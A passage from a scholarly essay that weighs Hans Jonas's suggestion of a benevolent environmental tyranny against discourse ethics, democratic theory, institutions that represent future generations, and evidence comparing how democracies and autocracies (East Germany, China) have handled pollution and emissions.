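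Jonas thought it was a dangerous confusion to treat the market economy's moment of triumph as proof that it could deal with the environmental crisis it had done so much to cause. He still thought voters cared more about their jobs and incomes over the next few years than about the future of the planet. He wished that democracy and the market were the right answer for the long run, but said that neither he nor anyone else could be sure they were. He asked himself what would be better than democracy and said he had no idea.

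The interviewer then suggested that protecting nature requires a democratic principle, because people can do it only if they come to an understanding with one another and give up their selfish interests. Jonas called this an excellent argument. He said a freely reached consensus would be democratic and clearly the best basis for managing humanity's relationship with nature. But it would have to be global, and he did not see how rich and poor countries would reach it, especially since it might have to cover how many children people could have. He saw no democratic way to get there, but no alternative either. He thought an honest philosopher should admit to being perplexed. He would not even claim to have hope, only a duty not to give in to resignation.

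Jonas probably valued consensus because people are more likely to keep to limits they have accepted, and no world government exists to force them. He probably did not mean that agreement would make a policy right, since he had told Greisch and Gillen that people have often agreed on things that were anything but right.

### Warning or recommendation?

Scholars still disagree about what Jonas intended in 1979. According to Dinneen, the historian Richard Wolin complained in *Heidegger's Children* (2001) that readers had entirely neglected the political chapters, and pointed to Jonas's idea that a benign tyranny might be necessary. In *Hanso Jonaso atsakingos politikos vizija technologinėje civilizacijoje* (2021), Jokubaitis goes further, arguing that Jonas's ethics is inseparable from paternalism, leads to a defence of total government control and is incompatible with liberal democracy. He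 adds that a total technocratic government could completely dehumanise people, although Jonas wanted to protect genuinely human life.

Critics can find plenty of support in the book. Jonas called for extremely strict social discipline, wrote that the solution should come by compulsion if necessary, and complained that liberal states say more about rights than duties. His late remarks about family size also count against him, since few government intrusions into private life go further than limiting how many children people have.

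Even so, Jokubaitis overstates his case by attributing to Jonas the view that a government controlling every aspect of life would best protect humanity. Jonas had serious doubts about central planning, and in 1987 he wanted to make it harder for governments to approve dangerous things. But Jokubaitis is also asking where Jonas's ethics leads, and Jonas cannot answer that by saying he never wanted a dictatorship. The constitutional proposal is a better answer because it shows how a democracy could act on the imperative of responsibility when facing a new technology. Jonas never found a similar answer for consumption or population, so the objection still has force in those areas.

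Dinneen reads the same chapters as an exercise in the heuristics of fear. He thinks Jonas wanted readers to recoil from the kind of rule that an ecological crisis could make necessary, and to change their ways while they still had a choice. He compares this with Jonas's use of *Brave New World*. Jonas's 1987 remarks strongly support this reading, as do some passages from 1979 in which he regretted having to compare only tyrannies, preferred voluntary sacrifice, and hoped that the grim truth might inspire people after all.

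Other passages do not fit this interpretation. A writer who wanted people to dread tyranny would probably describe its prisons and informers, but Jonas described a tyranny with good intentions and the right information, considered how frugal its citizens might be, and said the thought of deceiving them did not frighten him. Dinneen himself remarks that the well-informed tyranny sounds like a modest utopian hope. He also wonders whether Jonas was a kind of new Machiavelli who partly concealed his teaching. This makes Dinneen's interpretation hard to test, because any passage that favours tyranny can count as part of the concealment.

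The main difficulty with Jonas's own account is that it changes when tyranny comes. In the speech, tyranny takes over after people have failed to act and the situation has become so extreme that there is no time for anything else. In the book, Jonas was asking which kind of government could prevent the catastrophe, and he doubted that democracies would act soon enough, so tyranny comes earlier, as a means of prevention. He could have replied that in 1979 he had assumed the situation was already apocalyptic, but then it makes little sense to say that we must not let things get that far.

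In both, however, Jonas preferred voluntary restraint to compulsion, and compulsion to ruin. He could therefore sincerely warn against tyranny and still be willing to accept it as a last resort, which is probably the fairest description of his position in 1979. Calling the whole discussion a warning leaves out this willingness and his belief at the time that tyranny might work better.

Furnari's objection to the noble lie, that nobody can impose responsibility by force, does not depend on what Jonas intended. Jonas more or less agreed with it in 1987, when he stressed voluntary limits. A tyrant can make people burn less fuel by rationing it, but cannot make them responsible. Jonas's position is not quite contradictory, though, because he wanted humanity to survive as well as to behave responsibly, and force can help with survival, just as laws against theft protect property without making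 thieves honest.

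## Answers from democratic theorists since the 1980s

In his last years Jonas called a freely reached consensus the best basis for living with nature. Some German philosophers had been arguing since 1980 that any duty to the future has to begin with free argument. They belonged to the school of discourse ethics, which Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas founded. Discourse ethics holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in free argument.

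Apel took up Jonas's book almost as soon as it appeared, in a West German radio course on practical philosophy in 1980 and 1981, as Dietrich Böhler recalls in *Was gilt?* (2019). He returned to it in an essay published in English as *The problem of a macroethic of responsibility to the future* (Apel, 1987) and in *Diskurs und Verantwortung* (Apel, 1988). In the title of one chapter of the 1988 book, he asks whether responsibility now means only preservation and self-limitation, or still liberation and the realisation of humanity as well, and he thought it had to mean both.

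### Apel's foundation in argument

Apel agreed with Jonas about the danger. *Ética, ecología y una vida auténtica sobre la tierra* (Miranda and Ferraro, 2018) quotes him as writing that people must, for the first time in history, take shared responsibility for the worldwide effects of their collective actions. But he rejected Jonas's return to metaphysics and looked for a starting point that nobody could deny without contradiction.

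Apel began with somebody who asks in earnest why anyone should be moral. That person is already arguing, and people who argue claim that something is right, give reasons for it, and accept that anybody with a better reason may prove them wrong. Somebody who says "I have good reasons for thinking that nobody need listen to reasons" undermines the claim by making it. Apel called this a performative contradiction, because the act of speaking conflicts with what is said. He concluded that everyone who argues has already accepted other people as equal partners, including people who are absent, since a reason that convinces only one's friends may still be a bad one. He called the full set of partners the ideal communication community, in which anyone could raise any objection and only reasons would count.

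In 1990, at a conference in Melbu, Norway, that Jonas attended, Apel used this idea to explain why humanity ought to continue. Böhler (2015) reports in *Hans Jonas und die Aufhebung der klassischen Philosophie* that Apel argued the living would have no right to end human existence even if they all agreed to it. People have agreed on mistakes before, and usually somebody later notices and reopens the question, but nobody could do so after this decision. It would prevent people from ever reaching an agreement that could survive every objection, and Apel thought everyone who argues has a duty to work towards such an agreement.

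Unlike fairness between generations, this argument condemns even a last generation that wrongs no successors. It also keeps Jonas's worry about irreversible acts but drops his claims about purposes in nature. However, it proves less than Apel wanted, because people who stop arguing do not contradict themselves, just as a chess player who quits breaks no rule of chess.

In *La ética en la era de la técnica*, Becchi makes a related objection, partly taken from the philosopher Karl-Heinz Ilting. He argues that Apel tries to derive the rules we must follow to live together from those we must follow to find out what is true, although the two sets of rules are different. Becchi points out that a free will is also free to choose evil. A murderer may still be able to reason, and showing him that he accepted certain norms when he argued about them doesn't bind him to obey them.

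Becchi's objection weakens Apel's claim to have found a foundation for all morality, but it does much less to defend the well-informed tyranny. A ruler who says people must obey because a catastrophe is coming is making a claim and giving a reason for it, so he owes an answer to those who doubt the forecast. If he refuses, his subjects have no reason to obey except fear of the police.

### Why survival cannot come first and argument later

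Apel wanted institutions in which citizens would work out their shared responsibility through argument, with the results open to public criticism. This suggests who should separate serious forecasts from fantasies, a question Jonas left open in 1979. A forecast of ruin is a factual claim, and outsiders can trust it to the extent that people with the knowledge and motive to refute it have tried and failed. A government that silences those people in order to save humanity loses its best means of finding out whether its measures work.

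Apel also thought that survival alone was too ambiguous a goal. According to Mateus de Lima's *O princípio responsabilidade de Hans Jonas e a crítica de Karl-Otto Apel* (2010), Apel feared that it could justify a Darwinist solution. Rich countries might, for instance, let the hungry die and count the smaller population as a success because the species would survive. Apel insisted on the just claims of all present and future people. He also doubted that people could preserve their world without progress, because technology and society had long shaped both human beings and their surroundings.

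This is partly unfair to Jonas, whose imperative protects *genuine* human life. But he ranked humanity's existence above the conditions of its life, and a ruler without enough food for everyone could use that ranking to justify letting some people go hungry. Apel's version gives the hungry a right to object before anyone decides what survival requires.

Apel knew that people do not yet govern their affairs by free argument. In the preface to the 1988 book, he warned that anyone who always acted as if they did would be leaving the consequences to God. A government negotiating with a hostile state, for example, cannot assume that the other side will yield to the better argument. Apel therefore divided his ethics into a part A, which justifies the ideal of free argument, and a part B, which covers responsible action while the conditions for that ideal are missing. Part B allows some strategic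 behaviour, including bargaining and perhaps deception, but also obliges people to help create those conditions.

Böhler's test for strategic action under part B is whether the ideal communication community would approve of it in the situation at hand. The community would surely approve of lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. A noble lie, told permanently to the whole public, is much harder to justify, because the people it deceives cannot take part in the argument that part B is supposed to prepare. Temporary emergency powers could pass the test if people can still criticise them and a parliament can end them.

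### How Böhler and Habermas used Jonas

Böhler, who ran the Hans Jonas Centre until 2018, thinks that Jonas was closer to discourse ethics than he realised. Jonas made an argument about what people may put at risk through their actions, and Böhler treats it as a test of whether everyone affected could consent. He says that an ethics of the future would be empty without the heuristics of fear and blind without this test.

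Böhler is right about the structure of the argument, but Jonas's political leader presumes the citizens' consent without asking for it. Burckhart (2012), in *Ethik der Verantwortung*, sees the same weakness in Jonas's two models of responsibility, the parent with a child and the politician with citizens. Both are hierarchical, with one side acting and the other receiving care. Burckhart thinks that responsibility is always shared with others whose points of view one has to take into account. Unlike a two-year-old being vaccinated, a citizen facing a fuel ration can discuss it, and may know something about its effects that the minister does not.

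Habermas used Jonas more selectively. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001, English 2003), he took up Jonas's remark that the power of the living over later people, once exercised, becomes the power of the dead over the living, and applied it to parents who choose their child's genes. A grown child can argue with how her parents raised her and partly free herself from it, but she cannot argue with a genetic design. Habermas feared that she might no longer see herself as the author of her own life or as her designers' equal. He would allow genetic treatment of serious diseases, because one may presume the future person would agree to it.

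Jonas had objected to designing people because he thought it damages what a human being is. Habermas reached a similar limit by asking what the designed person could later say to the designer. His argument is easier to defend to people who do not share Jonas's view of nature. It also gives a fairly definite criterion for treating some technologies more strictly than others, namely whether those affected will be able to respond and change what was done to them.

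### Spaemann's objection

In his 1987 speech for Jonas, Spaemann attacked discourse ethics. He valued public discussion, but he denied that it is the source of moral duty or that agreement proves anything true. The conditions under which humanity can survive on Earth, he said, are not subject to a vote. If people carelessly agree on something false, it stays false, and others who could not take part in the discussion suffer the consequences.

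Spaemann's second argument used Jonas's example of the newborn, who cannot take part in discussion. He argued that the duty to care for the child, and to help it take part one day, comes before any discussion. He added that discussions end with the people who hold them, so we will not be there when later people discuss what we did.

Discourse ethicists can accept the first argument. They do not think that a vote changes the climate, and they distinguish a majority on a given day from an agreement that could survive all objections. Physical limits do not depend on what people agree, but somebody must still decide what to believe about them. Spaemann himself said that nobody has privileged access to the conditions of survival and that we have to discuss them, and he offered no better method.

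The second argument is stronger. If a norm were valid merely because everyone taking part accepted it, adults could agree to neglect infants. Discourse ethics avoids this by requiring that all those *affected* could accept the norm, whether or not they can speak. Burckhart even includes the interests of animals and lifeless parts of nature. People who can speak must argue for those who cannot, as a lawyer does for a baby who has inherited a house.

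This kind of representation is flawed because the unborn cannot dismiss a bad representative as a client can dismiss a bad lawyer, and people with opposite policies can both claim to speak for them. One advocate may say that later generations need clean air, another that they need the wealth that industry creates. The best available check is to have advocates argue in public against opponents who may also appeal to the future. The need for this check supports giving advocates a say in decisions but not the power to make them.

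Spaemann's own speech shows why the check matters. He went on to say that anyone truly gripped by the idea of responsibility must be alarmed by 200,000 abortions a year in West Germany. Many people who shared his concern for the future disagreed with him about abortion. A ruler who treated Spaemann's view as another truth not subject to a vote would have settled one of the most disputed questions in ethics by decree.

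### Choosing and correcting the wise ruler

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the American political scientist Robert Dahl asked how a knowledgeable elite would form, a question Jonas had set aside. Dahl considered rule by a qualified minority, which he called "guardianship," the most serious rival democracy had ever had. He also thought Americans had already accepted guardianship for nuclear strategy, where a few officials and specialists made decisions that could kill everyone else.

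Dahl objected that guardians would need more than technical knowledge. A physicist can estimate what a warhead will destroy, but deciding how much risk of war to accept in order to deter an enemy requires weighing one evil against another. People cannot learn this from any science, so guardians could not be selected by examination, and somebody would have to choose them. If the people are competent to recognise wise rulers, they are probably competent to do much of the ruling. If the rulers choose themselves, nobody else has checked whether they are wise.

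Even if the right people did come forward, they would still lack legitimacy. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund answered the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Apel, who had opinions as a citizen on whether West Germany should nationalise its banks, kept to a similar rule when he wrote that he could not judge the question as a philosopher.

Even wise rulers make mistakes about new technology, and Jonas made one himself. Böhler quotes his recollection of a talk with the philosopher Karl Jaspers in 1945, a few weeks after the atomic bombs fell on Japan. Jonas told Jaspers that peaceful nuclear energy would be cheap, inexhaustible and easy to produce, and he imagined a paradise of leisure. He was well informed and well-intentioned, and he later thought that he had been badly wrong. Jonas lost nothing by changing his mind, but a ruler who had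 staked his authority on the same forecast and built the reactors would have found it much harder.

The philosopher Karl Popper had argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that people should ask how to arrange their institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers do not do too much damage, rather than "Who should rule?", which he considered the wrong question. He thought the great merit of democracy was that voters can remove a government without bloodshed. Voters do not need to be wise to do this, only to notice that something has gone wrong.

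Kolednjak (2025) notes in *The Limits of Tolerance and Responsibility* that Popper assumed rational reform can reverse harmful developments, whereas Jonas feared technology because some of its harm is irreversible. Voters gain very little from being able to dismiss a government after a catastrophe. This is the best objection to the argument from error correction, and it means that elections alone are not enough. But the remedy is criticism before the decision, when engineers and neighbours can still point out what the planners missed, and a tyranny usually suppresses that too.

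The dangers Jonas described would also outlast any ruler. Suppose the first ruler is wise, and each successor to a wise ruler has an 80 per cent chance of being equally wise. If each reign lasts 20 years, restraint over 200 years requires ten wise rulers in a row. The chance that all nine successors are wise is 0.8⁹, or about 13 per cent. Democracies elect foolish governments too, and more often, but a foolish dictator may stay for decades and choose his own heir, using the powers that his wise predecessor collected.

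Deception would make all this worse. If leaders secretly aim at austerity while promising abundance, scientists cannot publish figures that would reveal the real aim, and local officials have to report progress towards the false one. People who fear punishment also hide their opinions, so the ruler cannot tell whether they support him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). Rulers who deceive the public would therefore gradually lose the information that justified obeying them. Jonas noticed that subordinates in a centralised system flatter their superiors, but he did not apply the point to his own well-informed tyrant.

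### The many and the knowledgeable

These arguments show that tyrants are dangerous, but not that ordinary citizens can judge difficult risks. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argued in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that they can, and that a large, varied group will often judge better than a small group of the most able people.

Part of her case is that a group's average estimate can be more accurate than its members' estimates typically are. Suppose three people estimate that the sea will rise 60, 100 and 170 centimetres at their town over a century, and the true figure is 100. Their individual errors average about 37 centimetres, but their average estimate is 110, which is wrong by only 10 because the low and high guesses partly cancel out.

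Voting can have a similar effect. If each of 101 voters has a 55 per cent chance of choosing the better of two options, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 voters the figure rises above 99 per cent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the general result in 1785.

Landemore put even more weight on discussion. People who think in different ways get stuck at different points, so one can carry on where another has given up, while experts with the same training tend to get stuck at the same point. Nobody knows in advance what knowledge the next political problem will require. An angler, for example, may be the first to notice that fish are dying. Landemore therefore concluded that the safest course is to include everyone, or a random sample of the population.

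Jason Brennan, an American philosopher, gave the most forceful reply in *Against Democracy* (2016). One vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues or give up beliefs they enjoy. He argued that their errors are therefore not random. If the three estimates had all erred in the same direction, at 60, 70 and 80 centimetres, their average would be 70, which is no more accurate than the typical estimate. Condorcet's result also reverses when voters are more likely to be wrong than right. If each of 1,001 voters has only a 45 per cent chance of being right, the majority is almost certain to be wrong.

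Brennan held that people have a right to competent government, just as a defendant has a right to a jury that pays attention to the evidence. He proposed experiments with epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. One version would give extra votes to those who pass a test of basic political knowledge. Another would let a council of qualified citizens veto bad laws but not make new ones.

Brennan is right that adding more voters does not correct a bias they share, and short-termism may well be one. However varied today's voters are, none of them will live in the twenty-third century, so Landemore's argument gives more reason to trust their forecasts than their willingness to act on them. But a test of knowledge would not select people who care about the twenty-third century either. Those who passed would tend to be better educated and richer than average, and such people usually consume more.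 Brennan also keeps elections and constitutional limits on power, so his argument does not support a tyranny like the one Jonas considered.

Landemore has since argued for assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, whose members have the time and the motive to study a problem. In France, 150 such citizens met in 2019 and 2020 to propose ways of cutting emissions. Their 149 proposals included a lower speed limit on motorways and a ban on many domestic flights. After hearing the evidence, these ordinary people were willing to recommend limits on their own consumption, a willingness Jonas had thought nobody could count on. But the assembly had no power to impose its proposals. President Macron refused the speed limit, and parliament passed a much weaker ban on flights.

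### Trustees of self-government

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, accepted much of Jonas's complaint about elected governments. In "Representing Future Generations" (2010), he called their short-termism "presentism".

Thompson thought officials would find it difficult to represent the interests of later people, because nobody knows what those people will want. But whatever they want, they will need to be able to make decisions together. He therefore proposed that the living act as trustees of the democratic process, making sure that future citizens have at least as much competent control over their collective decisions as people have today. For example, a government might have to publish a statement of how a major law would affect posterity and explain any narrowing of later choices.

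Thompson's principle resembles Jonas's idea that we owe later people the ability to be responsible, but it rules out tyranny as a means. A generation that gave up elections to protect its successors would be giving away what it held in trust for them. The principle also covers much environmental harm, because people who inherit a ruined coast have fewer decisions left to make about it. It offers less guidance on policies that leave later citizens poorer but still self-governing, and it doesn't explain why a parliament would keep to the trust when voters want something else.

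The Norwegian philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli (2009) suggested enforcing such a trust by letting one third of a parliament's members demand a referendum on a law that threatened later generations, or delay the law until after the next election. His proposal is close to the supermajority that Jonas recommended in 1987, but it gives living voters the final decision.

### Offices for future generations

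Several countries have set up bodies to represent future generations. Finland's parliament created a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members, ordinary members of parliament from different parties, study long-term questions, assess new technologies and respond to a report on the future that the government submits once each electoral term. The committee normally doesn't handle bills, so it can raise a subject early but cannot stop a law. This limit may partly explain why it has lasted for more than 30 years.

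Israel went further in 2001, when the Knesset created a Commission for Future Generations under the retired judge Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from public bodies and give an opinion on bills in a dozen fields, though not on defence or foreign policy. He could also ask for time to prepare his opinion. A delay near the end of a session can kill a bill, so members of the Knesset had reason to bargain with him. They appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006, and they abolished the post in 2010. Critics had complained about its cost and its interference with the legislature.

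Hungary's parliament elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp as its first commissioner for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints, call on polluters to stop and challenge official decisions. Viktor Orbán's party then won a two-thirds majority, wrote a new constitution and, from 2012, reduced the office to a deputy under a general ombudsman, with weaker powers. The deputy has still had some influence. In 2018 the Constitutional Court struck down a law he had opposed, which would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit, although the president, not the deputy, referred the case to the court.

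Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. A 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and allows the commissioner to review their conduct and make recommendations. Public bodies must follow the recommendations or publish their reasons for declining. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, campaigned against a new motorway across wetlands near Newport. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road, although a planning inspector had recommended it. He cited the cost, but said he would have refused on environmental grounds even if the money had been available.

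Howe had no power to stop the road herself, and it is hard to say how much difference she made. The law is also difficult to enforce in court. In the same year, campaigners relied on it to fight a school closure, but a judge refused to let the case go ahead and described its duties as general and aspirational. In *No Time to Lose* (2025), the Auditor General for Wales concluded that the law had influenced how public bodies worked but had not brought about the intended system-wide change.

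The bodies that could obstruct a government lost their powers, while those that mainly give advice survived. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and Orbán weakened many institutions that had nothing to do with the future. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if Jonas was right about whom elected politicians answer to. In *Can Democracy Safeguard the Future?* (2021), the political scientist Graham Smith thinks these offices are fragile partly because few citizens feel the offices belong to them. He recommends connecting them to assemblies chosen by lot. An office with public support would be harder to abolish quietly, though a hostile majority could still abolish it.

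### The German climate order of 2021

Constitutional courts are harder to abolish. On 24 March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints about the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019, several of them from young people. The Act required Germany to cut its emissions to 55 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030 but said too little about what would happen after that.

The court reasoned from a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that a country can still emit while doing its part to keep warming within a given limit. Government advisers had put Germany's remaining budget at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. The Act would have let the country use nearly all of it by 2030, leaving less than one billion tonnes, or about two years' emissions at the rate allowed for 2030. Because almost everything people do still causes emissions, from heating a flat to driving to work,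 a later government would then have to restrict nearly every part of life suddenly and severely.

The judges treated delay as an advance interference with constitutionally guaranteed freedom. Parliament had to spread the burden over time, so that one generation did not use up most of the budget under mild restrictions and leave the next with drastic ones. Relying partly on the environmental article of 1994, the court created a legal duty close to Jonas's warning that self-indulgence would lead people to lose their political freedom.

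It also partly answered the question of how credible a forecast must be. Where the science is uncertain, it said, the legislature must take account of sufficiently reliable indications that serious or irreversible harm is possible. A coherent story of disaster is not enough to meet this standard, but proof is not required.

The order was narrower than many reports of it suggested. The judges told parliament to set out what would follow after 2030, but they did not find the 2030 target too low or choose a new one. The complainants won because they would probably still be alive when the restrictions came. The court held that the state has a duty to protect future generations, but that people not yet born have no rights of their own to enforce. Complainants would therefore find it much harder to bring a case about a danger that would cause harm only after everyone now living had died.

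Parliament responded within months by raising the target for 2030 to 65 per cent and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 it relaxed the rules that had forced ministries to act when their sectors, such as transport, missed a yearly limit. In May 2025 the government's Council of Experts on Climate Change expected Germany to stay narrowly within its total emissions allowance up to 2030, helped by the pandemic and a weak economy, but to miss its later targets without further measures.

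## How autocracies and democracies have behaved

Germany's division from 1949 to 1990 comes close to an experiment on Jonas's claim about tyranny. The two states had the same language and much the same industrial past, but in East Germany voters could not remove the ruling communist party. If rule without consent restrains people better, East Germany should have been less polluted than West Germany.

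### What came out after 1989

The Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, Germany's federal agency for civic education, gives emissions for 1988 in *Die Wirtschaft in der DDR* (2020):

| Kilograms per inhabitant, 1988 | East Germany | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 319.3 | 21.3 |
| Dust | 134.2 | 8.7 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 31.3 | 46.7 |

In the 1980s, annual sulphur dioxide levels around Leipzig and Bitterfeld averaged more than 400 micrograms per cubic metre. That was about four times the level in the Ruhr, West Germany's coal and steel district, according to the German Environment Agency's *30 years of unified Germany*. East Germany did better only on nitrogen oxides, which come largely from traffic. East Germans had fewer cars, though many wanted one and waited ten years or more for a Trabant. This fits Jonas's suspicion that people under communism consumed less mainly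 because their economies produced less.

Fuel explains part of the gap. East Germany got 70 per cent of its primary energy from lignite (Thriene, 1992), a dirty coal. But West Germany had coal plants too, and it made them install filters. West Germans emitted 45 kilograms of sulphur dioxide per head in 1983, according to estimates a British minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1986). That was already less than Britain's 66 kilograms, and five years later the West German figure had halved. East Germany's total fell only from 5.3 million tonnes in 1985 to 5.2 million in 1989, according to its own last yearbook, the *Statistisches Jahrbuch der DDR* (1990).

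Outsiders had to guess at these numbers while East Germany existed. Its government made environmental data secret in 1982. Economists at the DIW, a research institute in West Berlin, estimated that the country emitted nearly 5 million tonnes that year, or about 300 kilograms per head. The minister put the 1983 figure at 239 kilograms per head. According to the Geophysical Institute in Alaska, officials in Halle proudly told a reporter from *Science* after the Wall fell that they no longer had to lock the closet where they kept the pollution charts. People could see and smell the pollution, but Time's *Where The Sky Stays Dark* reported that those who complained too loudly risked harassment as dissidents.

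East Germany passed extensive environmental legislation in the late 1960s and early 1970s, earlier than most countries. According to *Environmental Policy and the Environmental Movement in East Germany*, Erich Honecker's government then shifted its priorities to consumer goods and welfare. Honecker faced no real elections, but he still needed to keep people quiet, and he did so with immediate benefits. Jonas had blamed short-termism on voters, but a dictator who fears unrest has a similar reason to put the present first.

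Production targets made matters worse, because factory managers earned bonuses for output and none for clean air. The state owned the factory and the inspectorate, so a fine moved money from one public account to another, and neighbours had little chance of winning damages. Targets also drove Soviet whaling. The biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham estimated in "Too Much Is Never Enough" (2014) that Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 whales in the twentieth century that their government never reported. The crews were chasing quotas that rose each time they met them, though the country had little use for much of the catch.

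### Lübbe's argument from scarcity

In *Der Markt, die Moral und die Demokratie*, which the journal *Via Regia* printed in 1999, the philosopher Hermann Lübbe used this record to criticise Jonas. He recalled Jonas's view that socialism ought to be better at steering civilisation because it claimed to unite individual and collective interests. The opposite had happened, as Jonas conceded before he died. Lübbe wrote that in 1989 the chemical works at Bitterfeld, with at least 12,000 workers, still cleaned its waste water only mechanically, and that the Elbe carried 17 times as much pollution as the Rhine. East Germans used over 1.3 times as much electricity at home as West Germans, with far fewer appliances.

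Lübbe's explanation was that people look after scarce things only if they notice the scarcity, and that prices make them notice. He also thought no planning office could process enough information to match production to people's needs. He concluded that economic freedom is a human right and that central planning violates it, because planning wastes resources and leaves later generations worse off.

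He was probably right about electricity, which East Germany sold to households far below cost, but his explanation works less well for the rivers. Even in a market economy, a factory pays for what it pours into a river only if a law makes it pay. The Rhine itself was filthy around 1970, and it recovered because governments, under pressure from an angry public, built treatment plants and limited pollution. People in the twenty-third century also cannot bid for clean air today. West Germany had market prices, free elections and a free press, and East Germany had none of these, so comparing the two cannot show which mattered most.

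### Comparing many countries

Political scientists have tried to overcome the shortage of cases by comparing every country they have data for. Their early findings conflicted. Midlarsky's *Democracy and the Environment* (1998) found that democracy was associated with more deforestation, carbon dioxide emissions and soil erosion. Quan Li and Rafael Reuveny's "Democracy and Environmental Degradation" (2006), using data on up to 143 countries, found that democracy was associated with lower emissions of carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides and with less deforestation, land degradation and water pollution, though the size of the effect varied a good deal.

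Bättig and Bernauer (2009), in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, measured governments' climate commitments separately from their results in 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. They scored commitment by whether and how fast each government had ratified the United Nations climate treaties, filed its reports and paid its dues. A country with Canada's democracy score, the highest, scored 19 points higher on a 100-point scale of commitment than an otherwise similar country with China's, the lowest. It scored only 6 points better on emissions per head, and they found no clear effect of democracy on whether emissions were rising or falling.

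Ratifying a treaty and filing a report take little effort, so the smaller number matters more. Rich democracies had the widest gap between words and deeds. Democracies also had particular trouble with transport, where cuts would restrict how people get about. Jonas would have recognised this pattern, as well as a result from von Stein (2020). *Democracy, Autocracy, and Everything in Between* measured free elections separately from civil liberties and from checks on the government. With the other two held constant, freer elections were associated with higher greenhouse gas emissions, sulphur dioxide emissions and energy use. This supports Jonas's complaint about voters, but it is not an argument for tyranny, because tyrants get rid of the liberties and the checks along with the elections.

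Corruption explains some of the differences among democracies. Povitkina (2018), in *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change*, followed 144 countries from 1970 to 2011. Where corruption was low, more democratic countries emitted less carbon dioxide per head. On her estimates, in a country almost free of corruption, each extra point on a ten-point democracy scale was associated with about 16 per cent lower emissions. But only about a third of the countries had corruption low enough for democracy to make any difference. She gives the example of Jamaica, a corrupt democracy, and Azerbaijan, a corrupt autocracy, which could swap regimes without changing their emissions.

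Povitkina's findings about autocracies are more relevant to Jonas, who thought the great advantage of a tyranny was that reliable officials would carry out its decisions. The less corrupt autocracies did not have lower emissions than the corrupt ones. Honest officials carry out whatever their rulers want, which in Saudi Arabia, one of her examples, is to sell oil.

Wealth makes all these comparisons hard to interpret. Most rich countries are democracies, and rich people consume more but can also afford cleaner technology. Researchers adjust for income, but no adjustment removes every effect of wealth. Rich democracies can also import goods whose production pollutes somewhere else. If a steelworks moves from Germany to China and Germans go on buying the steel, Germany's recorded emissions fall without any benefit to the climate. Bernauer, Böhmelt and Henninger (2025), in *Shifting environmental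 pollution abroad contributes to lower emissions in democracies*, examined 161 countries from 1990 to 2015. Among the more democratic countries, domestic emissions were 1.75 tonnes per head lower at high levels of this offshoring than at low levels. Among the less democratic ones, the difference was only 0.75 tonnes.

Following the same country as its government changes is more informative. Chesler, Javeline and colleagues (2023), in *Is Democracy the Answer to Intractable Climate Change?*, compared countries that moved towards democracy with composites of similar countries that did not, and found no significant effect on emissions. Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025), in *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, studied declines in democracy across 160 countries from 1991 to 2022. Where democracy had declined by at least a tenth of the democracy scale, they found no significant change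 in emissions or in the number of climate policies adopted. However, they counted new policies, so they would have missed a government that stopped enforcing old ones.

*Exploring the democracy-climate nexus* (Lindvall and Karlsson, 2024) reviewed 72 such studies. Democracies tended to adopt better climate laws, but the evidence that they cut emissions more was weak. The Climate Change Leadership group at Uppsala University adds in its summary of the review that none of the 72 suggested autocracies do better. This literature therefore offers little reassurance that democracies can protect the climate, and even less support for abolishing elections to do so.

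### China

Average results across autocracies are a poor guide to how the best one performs, and admirers of authoritarian policy usually have China in mind. Mark Beeson argued in "The Coming of Environmental Authoritarianism" (2010) that environmental decline would make authoritarian rule more common in Asia, and perhaps more necessary. Bruce Gilley (2012) gave the usual description of the Chinese version, in which a few agencies decide quickly, the public takes part only when the state mobilises it, and individual freedom is restricted. He was less enthusiastic than people who cite him sometimes suggest, since he thought the system was better at producing policies than results.

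Shen (2024), in *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?*, largely agrees. She argues that a ruler can overrule industry to cut pollution, but he first has to want to, and she dates serious attention from China's leaders only to the period after 2012. He also has to find out whether local officials obey. In a democracy, residents, journalists and campaigners report violations at little cost to the government. China's leaders rely more on inspectors, whom they send out in waves. The first wave of central inspections penalised 29,000 firms, detained 1,527 people and disciplined more than 18,000 officials. Shen finds that repeated surprise visits improved compliance but were costly. Some of the contractors who were supposed to check companies' carbon figures for China's emissions market helped to falsify them.

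Beijing cut its annual average of fine particles in the air from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to about 30 in 2024. Few democracies have cleaned up a big city so fast. Yet the campaign began after a public outcry, prompted partly by the hourly readings that the American embassy posted from its roof. It also left some people without heating in the winter of 2017, when officials in northern China removed coal stoves before the gas supply was ready. Some schoolchildren had lessons outdoors because it was warmer in the sun than in their classrooms.

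China has also built more clean energy than any other country. In 2024 it installed about 277 gigawatts of solar power, more than the United States had installed in its entire history. This growth is partly due to central planning, but also to fierce competition among private manufacturers and to German electricity customers, who paid for solar power from 2000, when it was still expensive.

In the same year, however, China started building more coal power than it had in any year since 2015. It emits about a third of the world's carbon dioxide, and more per head than the European Union. Its emissions roughly levelled off in 2024 and 2025, which is an achievement for a growing economy, but the government did this mostly by expanding cleaner production. Jonas wanted a power that could make people content with less, whereas China's leaders have lately been urging their citizens to spend more.

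### The one-child policy

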